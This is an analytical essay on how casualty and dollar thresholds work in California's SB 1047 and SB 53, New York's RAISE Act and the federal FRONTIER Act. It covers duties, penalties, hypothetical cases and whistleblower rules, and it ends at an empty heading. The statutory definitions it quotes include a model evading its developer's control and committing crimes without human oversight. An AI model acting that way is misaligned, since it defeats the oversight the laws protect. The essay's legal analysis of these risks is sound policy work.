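# How the right severity threshold in AI law depends on the duty it triggers

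## Which AI laws define catastrophe by a number, and what can the number trigger?

Since 2024, the legislatures of California and New York have passed bills for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, which lawmakers call frontier models. The bills deal with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without human supervision. Bills in both states set severity thresholds, which are the numbers of people killed or injured, or the dollars of damage, at which a law treats a harm, or the risk of it, as catastrophic.

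The severity threshold is easy to confuse with other large numbers in the same laws. In California's SB 53, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Those figures determine which companies must comply, while the severity threshold determines what sort of disaster they must consider. Adding to the confusion, $500 million was an amount of damage in an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

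### The state laws and the federal bill

California's two houses passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks, or from a model that does, with limited human oversight, what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill put no number on "mass casualties". It also included other grave harms "of comparable severity", so the definition had no exact boundary even where it gave a dollar figure.

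Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 1047 as the stricter forerunner of the new law. SB 53 also uses a different term, "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the act, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a chatbot gave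 bad medical advice to thousands of people over a year and sixty of them died, the number of deaths would exceed the threshold, but this would not be a single incident or, on an ordinary reading, one of the listed kinds.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a higher casualty threshold than SB 53 but was amended to match it. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for critical harm at 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's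 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely and uses the same threshold of more than fifty people or more than $1 billion. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both laws could still be preempted, meaning that a valid federal law would override them where they conflict. Congress has considered this more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House legislative framework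 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement followed in 2026. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), but pressure can still change state law. Colorado rewrote its AI act, which was quite different from these two laws, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and the company xAI. At the start of December 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

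The most serious candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk again uses the fifty-person and billion-dollar figures (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would also stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of that clause's targets. The clause may not survive, because Trahan published an outline in November that would let stricter state laws stand, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

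| Law or bill | Casualty figure | Dollar figure | Main duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million of damage | Take reasonable care against critical harm; write and follow a safety protocol; undergo audits; report incidents; withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | State attorney general |
| SB 53, California (in force) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish reports on new models; report incidents | State attorney general |
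| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of property damage | Write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version; put safeguards in place; disclose serious incidents | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Much as in SB 53, plus a registration statement | State attorney general; Department of Financial Services for registration |
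| FRONTIER Act, federal (pending) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo audits; report incidents; obey emergency orders | U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders |

The casualty half of the newer definition requires death or serious injury to more than fifty people, though people often shorten it to "fifty deaths". An incident that seriously injures fifty-one people and kills nobody is therefore severe enough, while one that kills exactly fifty and injures no one else is not, unless the property damage is large enough. Even Trahan's office writes "50+" in its summary of a bill whose text reads "more than 50". Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act defines a serious injury, and that gap probably matters more than the difference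 between fifty and fifty-one people.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. SB 1047's $500 million threshold would have risen each year with inflation, whereas SB 53's is fixed and will lose real value as prices rise. SB 53 provides for a yearly review by California's Department of Technology of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. That review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, and the statute does not assign anyone to reconsider the fifty-person threshold.

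### Duties, liability and who can sue

A planning duty requires a company to write a plan for managing a risk, keep it up to date and follow it. SB 53 calls this plan a frontier AI framework and requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information or send it to an authority. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model when it releases the model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services when it discovers a "critical safety incident", the law's term for any of a short list of serious events.

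Liability is legal responsibility to pay damages or penalties, or to obey a court order, because of a breach or a harm. Much of the argument over these laws goes wrong by confusing civil penalties, which go to the state when someone breaks a law, with damages, which ordinarily compensate whoever suffered the loss. Under SB 53, a large developer that never publishes its framework can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million, even if nobody has been hurt. If its model helps someone poison a reservoir and a hospital wants to recover what it spent on the victims, the hospital is seeking damages, and the size of its claim depends on its losses. SB 53 does not provide that remedy, but it leaves other law unchanged, so the hospital could still try an ordinary negligence suit. In SB 1047, the California Legislature listed penalties and damages separately, alongside injunctions, which are court orders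 to do something or to stop.

In a civil action, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, sues a company on the state's behalf and can win money or a court order but cannot send anyone to prison. Victims do not control such a case. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and the New York State Senate text expressly denies individuals the right to sue over a breach of the act. California makes an exception for safety staff, who can sue if their employer punishes them for speaking up.

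SB 1047 would have imposed a statutory duty on developers to take reasonable care, the negligence-law standard that requires the precautions a sensible person would take against foreseeable harm. To judge whether a developer had met this standard, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been conclusive. A company can check whether it has published a document, but it cannot know in advance whether a judge will find its precautions reasonable. This uncertainty is a large part of why a duty of care is heavier than a duty to publish.

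### Three places for a number

A severity threshold can be part of the description of the risks that a company must manage, which is its main role in SB 53. A developer's framework must address catastrophic risks, and the fifty-person figure helps define them. The duty depends on the size of the model and of the company, and it applies even if nobody has been hurt. Developers therefore apply the figure to the harm they forecast. If a developer believes that the worst plausible misuse of its model would injure thirty people and do modest damage, its framework can leave that misuse out, but the framework must cover an incident of a listed kind that the developer expects to cause sixty casualties. Few forecasts of this sort are precise enough to tell thirty from sixty, which suggests that the exact figure matters less here than its prominence implies.

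The threshold can also be part of the event that triggers a duty. Under SB 53, a developer has fifteen days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and one kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Applying the threshold there means counting actual casualties or dollar losses. In the FRONTIER Act, the figure could lead to a suspension, which is much more serious than a report. If the Secretary of Commerce finds in writing that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one, the Secretary could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 90 days, and could renew the suspension only on a fresh finding. The finding would still be a forecast, but one made by an official. Defying the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

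A threshold can also limit liability. If a statute let victims sue a developer only when an incident had killed or seriously injured more than fifty people, that number would be a liability floor, a minimum size of harm below which no one can bring a claim. Victims of an incident with forty casualties would get nothing under that statute. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has such a floor. SB 1047 didn't have one either, since its $500 million figure helped define the harm that developers had to guard against and was not a minimum for bringing a claim.

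### The claim under test

A low severity threshold is plausibly easier to defend when it only makes a developer publish reports and write safety plans than when it grounds liability or enforcement by the attorney general, because a threshold set too low leads to some unnecessary paperwork in the first case and perhaps a ruinous lawsuit in the second. The Californian examples used to illustrate this contrast, SB 53 for the lighter duties and the proposed SB 1047 for liability and enforcement, do not fit it neatly. The attorney general also enforces SB 53, and SB 1047 would also have required developers to write and publish plans.

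Anyone who argues that fifty casualties is too low or too high a threshold is assuming, usually without saying so, a view of what the number should trigger. The objection that it is callous to ignore an incident with forty victims is strong against a liability floor but much weaker against a planning duty, because a plan that guards against the larger disaster will often guard against the smaller one too. The opposite objection, that fifty casualties is an ordinary bad accident rather than a catastrophe, is weak if the threshold only adds a chapter to a safety plan, but much stronger if it could let an official shut a model down. The FRONTIER Act attaches both consequences to one definition, so a reader could consistently accept the fifty in its section on safety plans and reject it in its section on emergency orders.

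## What did the $500 million figure do in SB 1047?

Under SB 1047, a developer could have owed a penalty only if it broke the bill's rules, and the $500 million figure did not set a minimum loss for liability. A violation could have led to a penalty over a single death, but a developer that followed the rules would have owed no penalty for a disaster costing $600 million. This follows from how the enrolled text, the version both houses sent to the governor, moves from definitions to duties and then to penalties.

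### The definition of critical harm

Section 22602(g) listed four kinds of critical harm, and the $500 million figure applied to only two of them, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and criminal conduct by a model with limited human oversight. For either one, $500 million of damage was enough even without casualties, though the criminal conduct had to be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The clause on weapons of mass destruction required mass casualties, regardless of property damage. The catch-all for harms of comparable severity had no figure of its own.

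The bill put no number on "mass casualties", so a developer who foresaw that its model might help someone poison twenty people could not have told from the text whether its duties extended to that attack. The dollar figure gave more guidance but also left room for argument. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not limit "damage" to property, so a lawyer could have tried to count the income that businesses lost during a blackout. The figure also covered the damage from a series of cyberattacks, whereas SB 53 counts only the damage from a single incident. Ten attacks on water systems that each did $60 million of damage could therefore have added up to a critical harm under SB 1047.

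Whatever its size, a harm fell outside the bill's definition of critical harm if it was done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model neither caused nor materially enabled it. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer. A billion-dollar attack on a power grid would probably have been excluded if the attacker had used the model only to correct the spelling in his emails. An earlier draft more broadly excluded harms that would not be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) narrowed that exclusion after noticing that it might cover stabbings by a robot, because the robot's maker could have stabbed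 the victims just as easily without it.

### The duties and the bar on release

Section 22603 required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to specify precautions that would meet the duty of reasonable care, and a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer had to consider whether someone could later modify the model to make it more dangerous, put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, and review the protocol every year. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the finished model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

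All of this is forecasting, so a company would have applied the $500 million figure to hypothetical attacks, much as developers now apply the fifty-person figure under SB 53.

Section 22603(c) went further than SB 53 does by barring a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Under an earlier draft, developers had to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this arguably required them only to try, and rewrote the clause as a plain prohibition. Developers did not need a licence, so each company would first have decided for itself whether the prohibition applied, knowing that the attorney general might later disagree.

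The bar depended on both the probability and the severity of harm, but the bill put a number only on the severity. In their summary, the sponsors explained an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is nearly circular. A one-in-twenty chance of a $600 million attack would surely have been unreasonable and a one-in-a-billion chance surely not, but the bill gave developers little guidance on the odds in between. For most release decisions, a court's view of which odds were acceptable would have mattered far more than whether the severity figure was $500 million or $400 million.

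Several duties did not mention critical harm. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, publish a redacted copy of its protocol and hire an outside auditor each year from 2026. Showing that a developer had broken some of these rules would not have required an estimate of how much damage the model might do.

### What the attorney general could recover

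Section 22606 let the attorney general sue over any violation of the act, but the conditions varied by remedy. A developer's violation of its safety duties could carry a civil penalty only if it caused death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or the theft or misappropriation of property, or if it constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The list does not include the terms "critical harm" or "mass casualties", or the dollar figure. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, likewise described the penalties as available in limited circumstances that included actual harm to a person or property.

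The bill capped a developer's penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. The cap did not depend on how much harm the model did. If two models had cost the same to train, a breach that killed one person carried the same maximum penalty as a breach that killed a thousand, although a court could have imposed less for the single death. Auditors and companies that rented out computing power faced separate penalties, capped at $50,000 for a first violation, which did not depend on harm.

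The attorney general could also seek damages, which would have grown with the loss, and here too the bill set no minimum. The bill allowed punitive damages under a section of California's Civil Code that reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud. A developer could not use a contract to shift any of this liability to its customers. In June, the Assembly committee had described damages for "persons aggrieved", but the enrolled text has only "monetary damages" and does not specify whose losses the attorney general could claim or how the money would reach the people harmed.

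Section 22606 also did not make harm a condition for injunctions, so a court could have ordered a developer to stop breaking the rules before any harm occurred. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, injunctions would have been harder to get than the text suggests, because California law allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and was trying to reassure its opponents, but his point about existing law does not depend on his motives.

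Section 22608 preserved all rights and remedies under existing law. A person injured by a model could still have sued for negligence, however small the injury and whether or not the attorney general acted. Even if the bill had made $500 million the minimum for the attorney general's new action, that minimum would not have applied to victims suing under other law.

### Four cases

The bill would have applied to a model only if the developer spent more than $100 million on computing power for it. For a model just above that threshold, the maximum penalty would have been about $10 million for a first violation and about $30 million for a later one.

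Suppose a developer tests its model thoroughly, follows a good protocol and installs sensible safeguards, but an attacker gets round them in a way nobody had foreseen and does $600 million of damage to a power grid. This would be a critical harm, and the developer would have had to report the incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. But if the developer broke no rule, it would have owed no penalty or damages under the bill, because the attorney general could sue only for a violation. The attorney general's best chance would have been the clause that barred release if "there is an unreasonable risk". Unlike the duty to install safeguards, that clause does not mention reasonable care, so the attorney general might have argued that the risk was there all along and that ignorance of it was no excuse. The developer would have replied that it is not unreasonable to run a risk that no reasonable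 investigation could uncover. The developer's reading is probably the better one, because the section on lawsuits describes section 22603 as requiring reasonable care.

Suppose the developer promises in its protocol to block users who want help attacking hospitals' computers, then switches the filter off to save money. An attacker uses the model to disable one hospital's systems, and a patient dies. One death is not mass casualties, and the damage is far below $500 million. But the developer violated its own protocol, and if the filter would have stopped the attack, that violation caused a death. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million as well as damages.

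An attack that did $50 million of damage without any violation would have had no legal consequences under the bill, just like the $600 million attack. In both cases, the victims could have recovered only what other law allowed. If a violation had caused the $50 million loss, the attorney general could have claimed both damages for the loss and the penalty.

In the last case, the developer's own tests show a serious chance that the model will help someone build a biological weapon capable of killing thousands, and the developer releases it anyway, but nobody has yet been harmed. The release would have violated section 22603(c). The attorney general could have sought an injunction at once but would have had no losses to claim as damages. A penalty would have depended on whether the release constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", which is ambiguous. If "imminent" describes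 both nouns, the attorney general would have had to show that an attack was close. If it describes only "risk", any threat to public safety would have been enough, and this model clearly poses one. Calvin explained the limit as a response to worries about premature enforcement, which favours the stricter reading.

The severity threshold matters most in this last case, because it determines whether the release was lawful. If the tests had pointed only to cyberattacks costing about $50 million, the ban on release would not have applied, even if such an attack had been quite likely.

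### Did the death have to be of the right kind?

The patient in the hospital died because of the sort of attack that the filter should have stopped. The bill is much less clear about deaths that have little to do with the purpose of the broken rule. Suppose a developer skips the biological-weapons tests its protocol promised, and those tests would have happened to reveal that the model recommends fatal doses of a common heart drug. A patient follows the recommendation and dies. The violation caused the death in the sense that the patient would have lived if the developer had run the tests, but the developer promised those tests in order to prevent weapons attacks.

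Read literally, section 22606 would have allowed the penalty, since it requires only "a violation that causes death". Legislators chose not to use their defined term for large disasters here, and they told courts to construe the act liberally. But the purpose of that instruction was to carry out the act's aims, and the legislative findings concern weapons of mass destruction and "the most severe risks". Negligence law also usually limits responsibility to the kinds of injury that made the conduct careless, and a court might well have read the same limit into the word "causes". On the most sensible reading, a single death would probably have been enough if it was of the kind the act was meant to prevent, so the penalty would have covered the patient in the hospital but not the one who took the heart drug. The bill was vetoed, so no court will have to decide the question.

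On a literal reading, the theft clause would also have penalized a developer whose poor security let a rival steal its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even though the developer was the victim of the theft. The bill also didn't explain how to count violations. A developer that skipped its tests and then released a dangerous model might have committed one violation or two, and a second could have carried the 30 percent maximum.

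### What a lower figure would have changed

Cutting the figure from $500 million to $50 million would have expanded the developer's duties but left the penalty clause unchanged. That clause already covered a single injury, and the maximum penalty depended on the cost of training.

Any attack that does $500 million of damage also does $50 million, so the chance that a model will enable at least $50 million of damage can never be lower than the chance that it will enable at least $500 million, and it will usually be higher. An imaginary model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage, and a 1 in 50 chance of enabling one that does at least $50 million. Lowering the figure from $500 million to $50 million would have meant that the developer had to defend releasing the model with a 1 in 50 chance of such an attack instead of 1 in 1,000.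 A court might have tolerated a higher chance of a smaller loss, which would have softened the effect, but the expected loss it had to consider would also have risen. Attacks that do at least $500 million of damage contribute at least $500,000 to the expected loss (one thousandth of $500 million). Attacks between the two figures have a probability of 19 in 1,000 and add at least $950,000.

With a lower figure, the bill would have blocked more releases. Developers would also have had to write more precautions into their protocols, and they would have had more ways to break the rules and a greater risk of being sued. The figure therefore affected liability indirectly, by helping to determine which acts counted as violations. Even a small harm from one of those acts could have led to a penalty.

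Other parts of the bill relied on the same definition. With a lower figure, developers would have had to report more incidents, and the bill would have protected staff who warned of smaller disasters. The Government Operations Agency had to update the computing threshold every year to target models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, so a lower figure might have led it to include smaller models. The agency could not have lowered the separate requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A lower figure would not have changed the part of the definition covering weapons of mass destruction, which had no dollar threshold.

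A lower figure in SB 1047 would have kept useful models off the market, because the ban on release was the heaviest duty the figure helped define. This is a better objection than the claim that a low figure is harder to defend when it grounds liability. That claim doesn't quite fit this bill, because lawsuits over small harms were already possible with the figure at $500 million.

### The August amendments and Anthropic's letters

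Until August 2024, the bill allowed more enforcement before any harm occurred than its later version did. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, objected in a 23 July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred. It argued that researchers were still working out which precautions were effective, so the state might well require the wrong ones. It said its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy had still uncovered many ambiguities.

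Anthropic proposed to deter developers by holding them responsible for outcomes. The state would require them to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer had failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, had made false statements about it, or had created an imminent and catastrophic risk. If shortcomings in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had carried out the attack. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist's use of a laptop, for which courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, because it has no realistic way to prevent such use. A developer can in principle train an AI system to avoid destructive behaviour. Anthropic expected its approach to appeal even to people who doubted that catastrophes were likely,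 since they could skip the precautions and accept liability if they were wrong.

In this scheme, the severity figure would have applied to an actual disaster, after which the developer faced the new liability, making it much closer to a liability floor. Anthropic wanted the quality of a protocol to count in judging reasonable care "if a catastrophic event does occur", and it described such an event as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The legislature did not go that far. In the enrolled bill, the quality of the protocol was relevant whenever a court assessed reasonable care, and harm as limited as a single injury could lead to a penalty. Anthropic had suggested allowing action over "imminent, catastrophic risks", but the penalty clause omits the word "catastrophic". Legislators also kept the catch-all for harms of comparable severity, which Anthropic had asked them to remove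 as vague.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of the other suggestions. His August amendments, as Calvin summarized them, limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat. They also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new agency that would have overseen developers, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. The Assembly committee's June analysis had attached the condition of harm or imminent risk to injunctions, damages and shutdown orders, and mentioned no such condition for the civil penalty. In the enrolled text, the condition applies to the civil penalty and no longer appears in the clauses on injunctions and damages. The attorney general could therefore still have gone to court before any harm, although a commentary in Tech Policy Press complained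 that Wiener had effectively erased the bill's enforcement mechanisms.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the remaining power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach", though a much narrower one than the earlier powers. But it judged that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, and said the amended text was about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own proposal.

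The same letter gives a reason to doubt that publication is enough. Anthropic warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted harder incentives, and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators or the regulation of insurance. Anthropic did not object to $500 million as too high or too low in either letter. In July it had complained only about the catch-all and the treatment of military and intelligence operations in the definition of critical harm.

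### The veto message

Governor Newsom did not object to the figure either. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions neither $500 million nor mass casualties. He criticized the thresholds for computing power and cost, which determined which developers the bill covered. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

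Newsom's silence is weak evidence of approval, since a governor need not comment on every clause of a bill he vetoes. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be clear and enforceable. His main argument would have made a severity threshold more important. He suggested that regulators might evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of its size. A law that did this would need another way to identify dangerous systems, and the severity of the harm they could do is an obvious candidate.

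Yet SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, still identifies frontier models by their computing power. He may have changed his mind about that measure, or found it easier to accept in a law that doesn't bar releases or impose a general duty of reasonable care.

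## What does the fifty-person figure do in SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

The fifty-person figure plays a smaller role in SB 53 than the $500 million figure did in SB 1047, because SB 53 neither bars dangerous releases nor imposes a general duty of reasonable care. The figure helps define catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk and must not mislead the public about it, and the law protects their safety staff when they warn about it. Changing the figure would affect each of these provisions differently.

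The number is only one part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes risks from information available in much the same form without a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. A catastrophic risk must also be "material", but the act, like SB 1047, sets no minimum probability. A developer that accepts its model could help someone poison sixty people may still leave the scenario out of its plan if it considers the chance too remote.

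### The safety plan

Section 22757.12(a) requires a frontier AI framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters. Four refer directly to catastrophic risk: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its models internally. The other six include the security of unreleased model weights and internal governance.

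Cutting the figure from fifty people to twenty would require a developer to consider more scenarios under the four headings that depend on the definition, but the developer could keep most of its text on security and governance. Raising the figure to a thousand would let the developer drop some scenarios. Either change would matter most for mid-sized harms, such as a chemical attack on a single building. An engineered pandemic would exceed any figure legislators are likely to choose.

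The word "approaches" makes this a light duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer that candidly described weak precautions might therefore comply. There is presumably some limit, because the act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a statement that the company does none of this would hardly fit that definition.

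New York's wording is a little stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the listed matters, so New York's attorney general would have a somewhat better argument against a vague plan. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a law firm's comparison, nevertheless treats the two states' frameworks as identical.

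Both laws let a company weaken its framework later without an official's approval. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

### Reports, public statements and staff

When a frontier developer releases a new model, section 22757.12(c) requires it to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The severity threshold does not affect this duty. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. A lower figure could add to these summaries only by changing the developer's own framework, because the summaries cover the assessments which that framework requires. If the framework provides for one test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent, the developer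 will summarize that test whether the law's figure is fifty or a hundred.

Section 22757.12(d) covers models that a company uses internally, perhaps to write software or do research. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. In New York, the state must agree to any alternative schedule. An earlier draft of SB 53 required developers to publish these assessments, but the final act keeps the summaries confidential. If the fifty-person figure were lower, officials would therefore learn more about internal risks, but the public would not.

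The ban on misleading statements, in section 22757.12(e), depends more directly on the number. Suppose a company's tests show a serious chance that its model will help someone carry out a chemical attack injuring seventy people, and its chief executive tells reporters that the model poses no catastrophic risk. That statement is false under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but it could be true if the figure were a hundred instead of fifty. The lower the number, the more reassurances of this kind the ban can cover. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

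One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, worried that the ban would discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that companies cannot stay silent, because the act also requires them to publish their plans and assessments. The first reader answered, correctly, that they could still keep quiet in interviews and blog posts. A lower figure would extend the ban to more risks, so companies could be penalized for careless remarks on more subjects. The effect is probably small, because the exception for reasonable statements should protect an honest speaker, though a cautious lawyer might still worry about what a chief executive says in an interview.

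The fifty-person figure could matter most to an individual under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added. The section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish such an employee for warning the authorities, or certain colleagues, if she has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The same protection applies if she reasonably believes the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers.

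An engineer who thinks her employer's model could help someone injure thirty people cannot rely on the first ground, because thirty casualties fall short of a catastrophic risk. She could rely on the second if she believed the company had ignored its own framework, and an older section of the Labor Code protects workers who report breaches of the law more generally. But if the company has kept its promises and broken no law, she could lose her case because the harm she feared involved twenty-one casualties too few. A lower figure would protect more warnings and give nervous employees one less reason to stay silent.

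The engineer has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to believe more than fifty people would have been hurt. If she shows that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules make the threshold less demanding, but it still applies. Three industry groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) complained to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the test was subjective and called for a bright line. The definition already contained a precise number, but that does not help much when an employee has to estimate the casualties of an attack that has not happened.

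New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster point out, so the fifty-person figure plays no such part there.

### What the attorney general can penalize

Under section 22757.15 of SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a missing or deficient document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a failure to comply with its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but this section sets no penalty for breaching them.

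SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in one respect, because its penalty does not depend on harm or an imminent threat. But far less money is at stake. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is a little under 0.2 percent of that revenue. SB 53 also gives the attorney general no claim for damages and no specific power to seek an injunction.

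SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking procedures, many of which it wrote itself, while SB 1047 would mainly have penalized it for taking inadequate care. One hypothetical developer publishes a modest framework that promises only a few tests, and it carries them out. Its model later helps an attacker injure two hundred people, and the company reports the incident on time. Because it broke no promise, it would probably owe nothing under SB 53, but under SB 1047 the attorney general could have argued that so thin a plan fell short of reasonable care. A second developer promises monthly tests and skips one, and no harm follows. It could owe up to $1 million under SB 53, but SB 1047 would have imposed no penalty unless the missed test had created an imminent risk or threat.

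The distinction is less clear when a developer makes substantive promises in its framework. If a developer promises not to release a model until outside testers have failed to defeat its safeguards, and then releases it early, the attorney general can penalize the early release. SB 53 lets the state enforce a restriction on release that a developer set for itself, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The legislature found that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the act's findings create no duty.

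SB 53's penalty clause does not mention the severity threshold. As in SB 1047, a lower figure would increase the risk of a penalty indirectly, by expanding what a compliant document must cover. But a developer that wrongly left a scenario out of its SB 53 framework would risk a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas the same misjudgement under SB 1047 could have led to an unlawful release. This difference is the best evidence in the two texts that a low figure is easier to defend in SB 53.

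Even so, in the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the industry groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and requested at least sixty days to correct mistakes. The final act provides no such period. For the same kinds of violation, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

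### How tightly the number binds a plan

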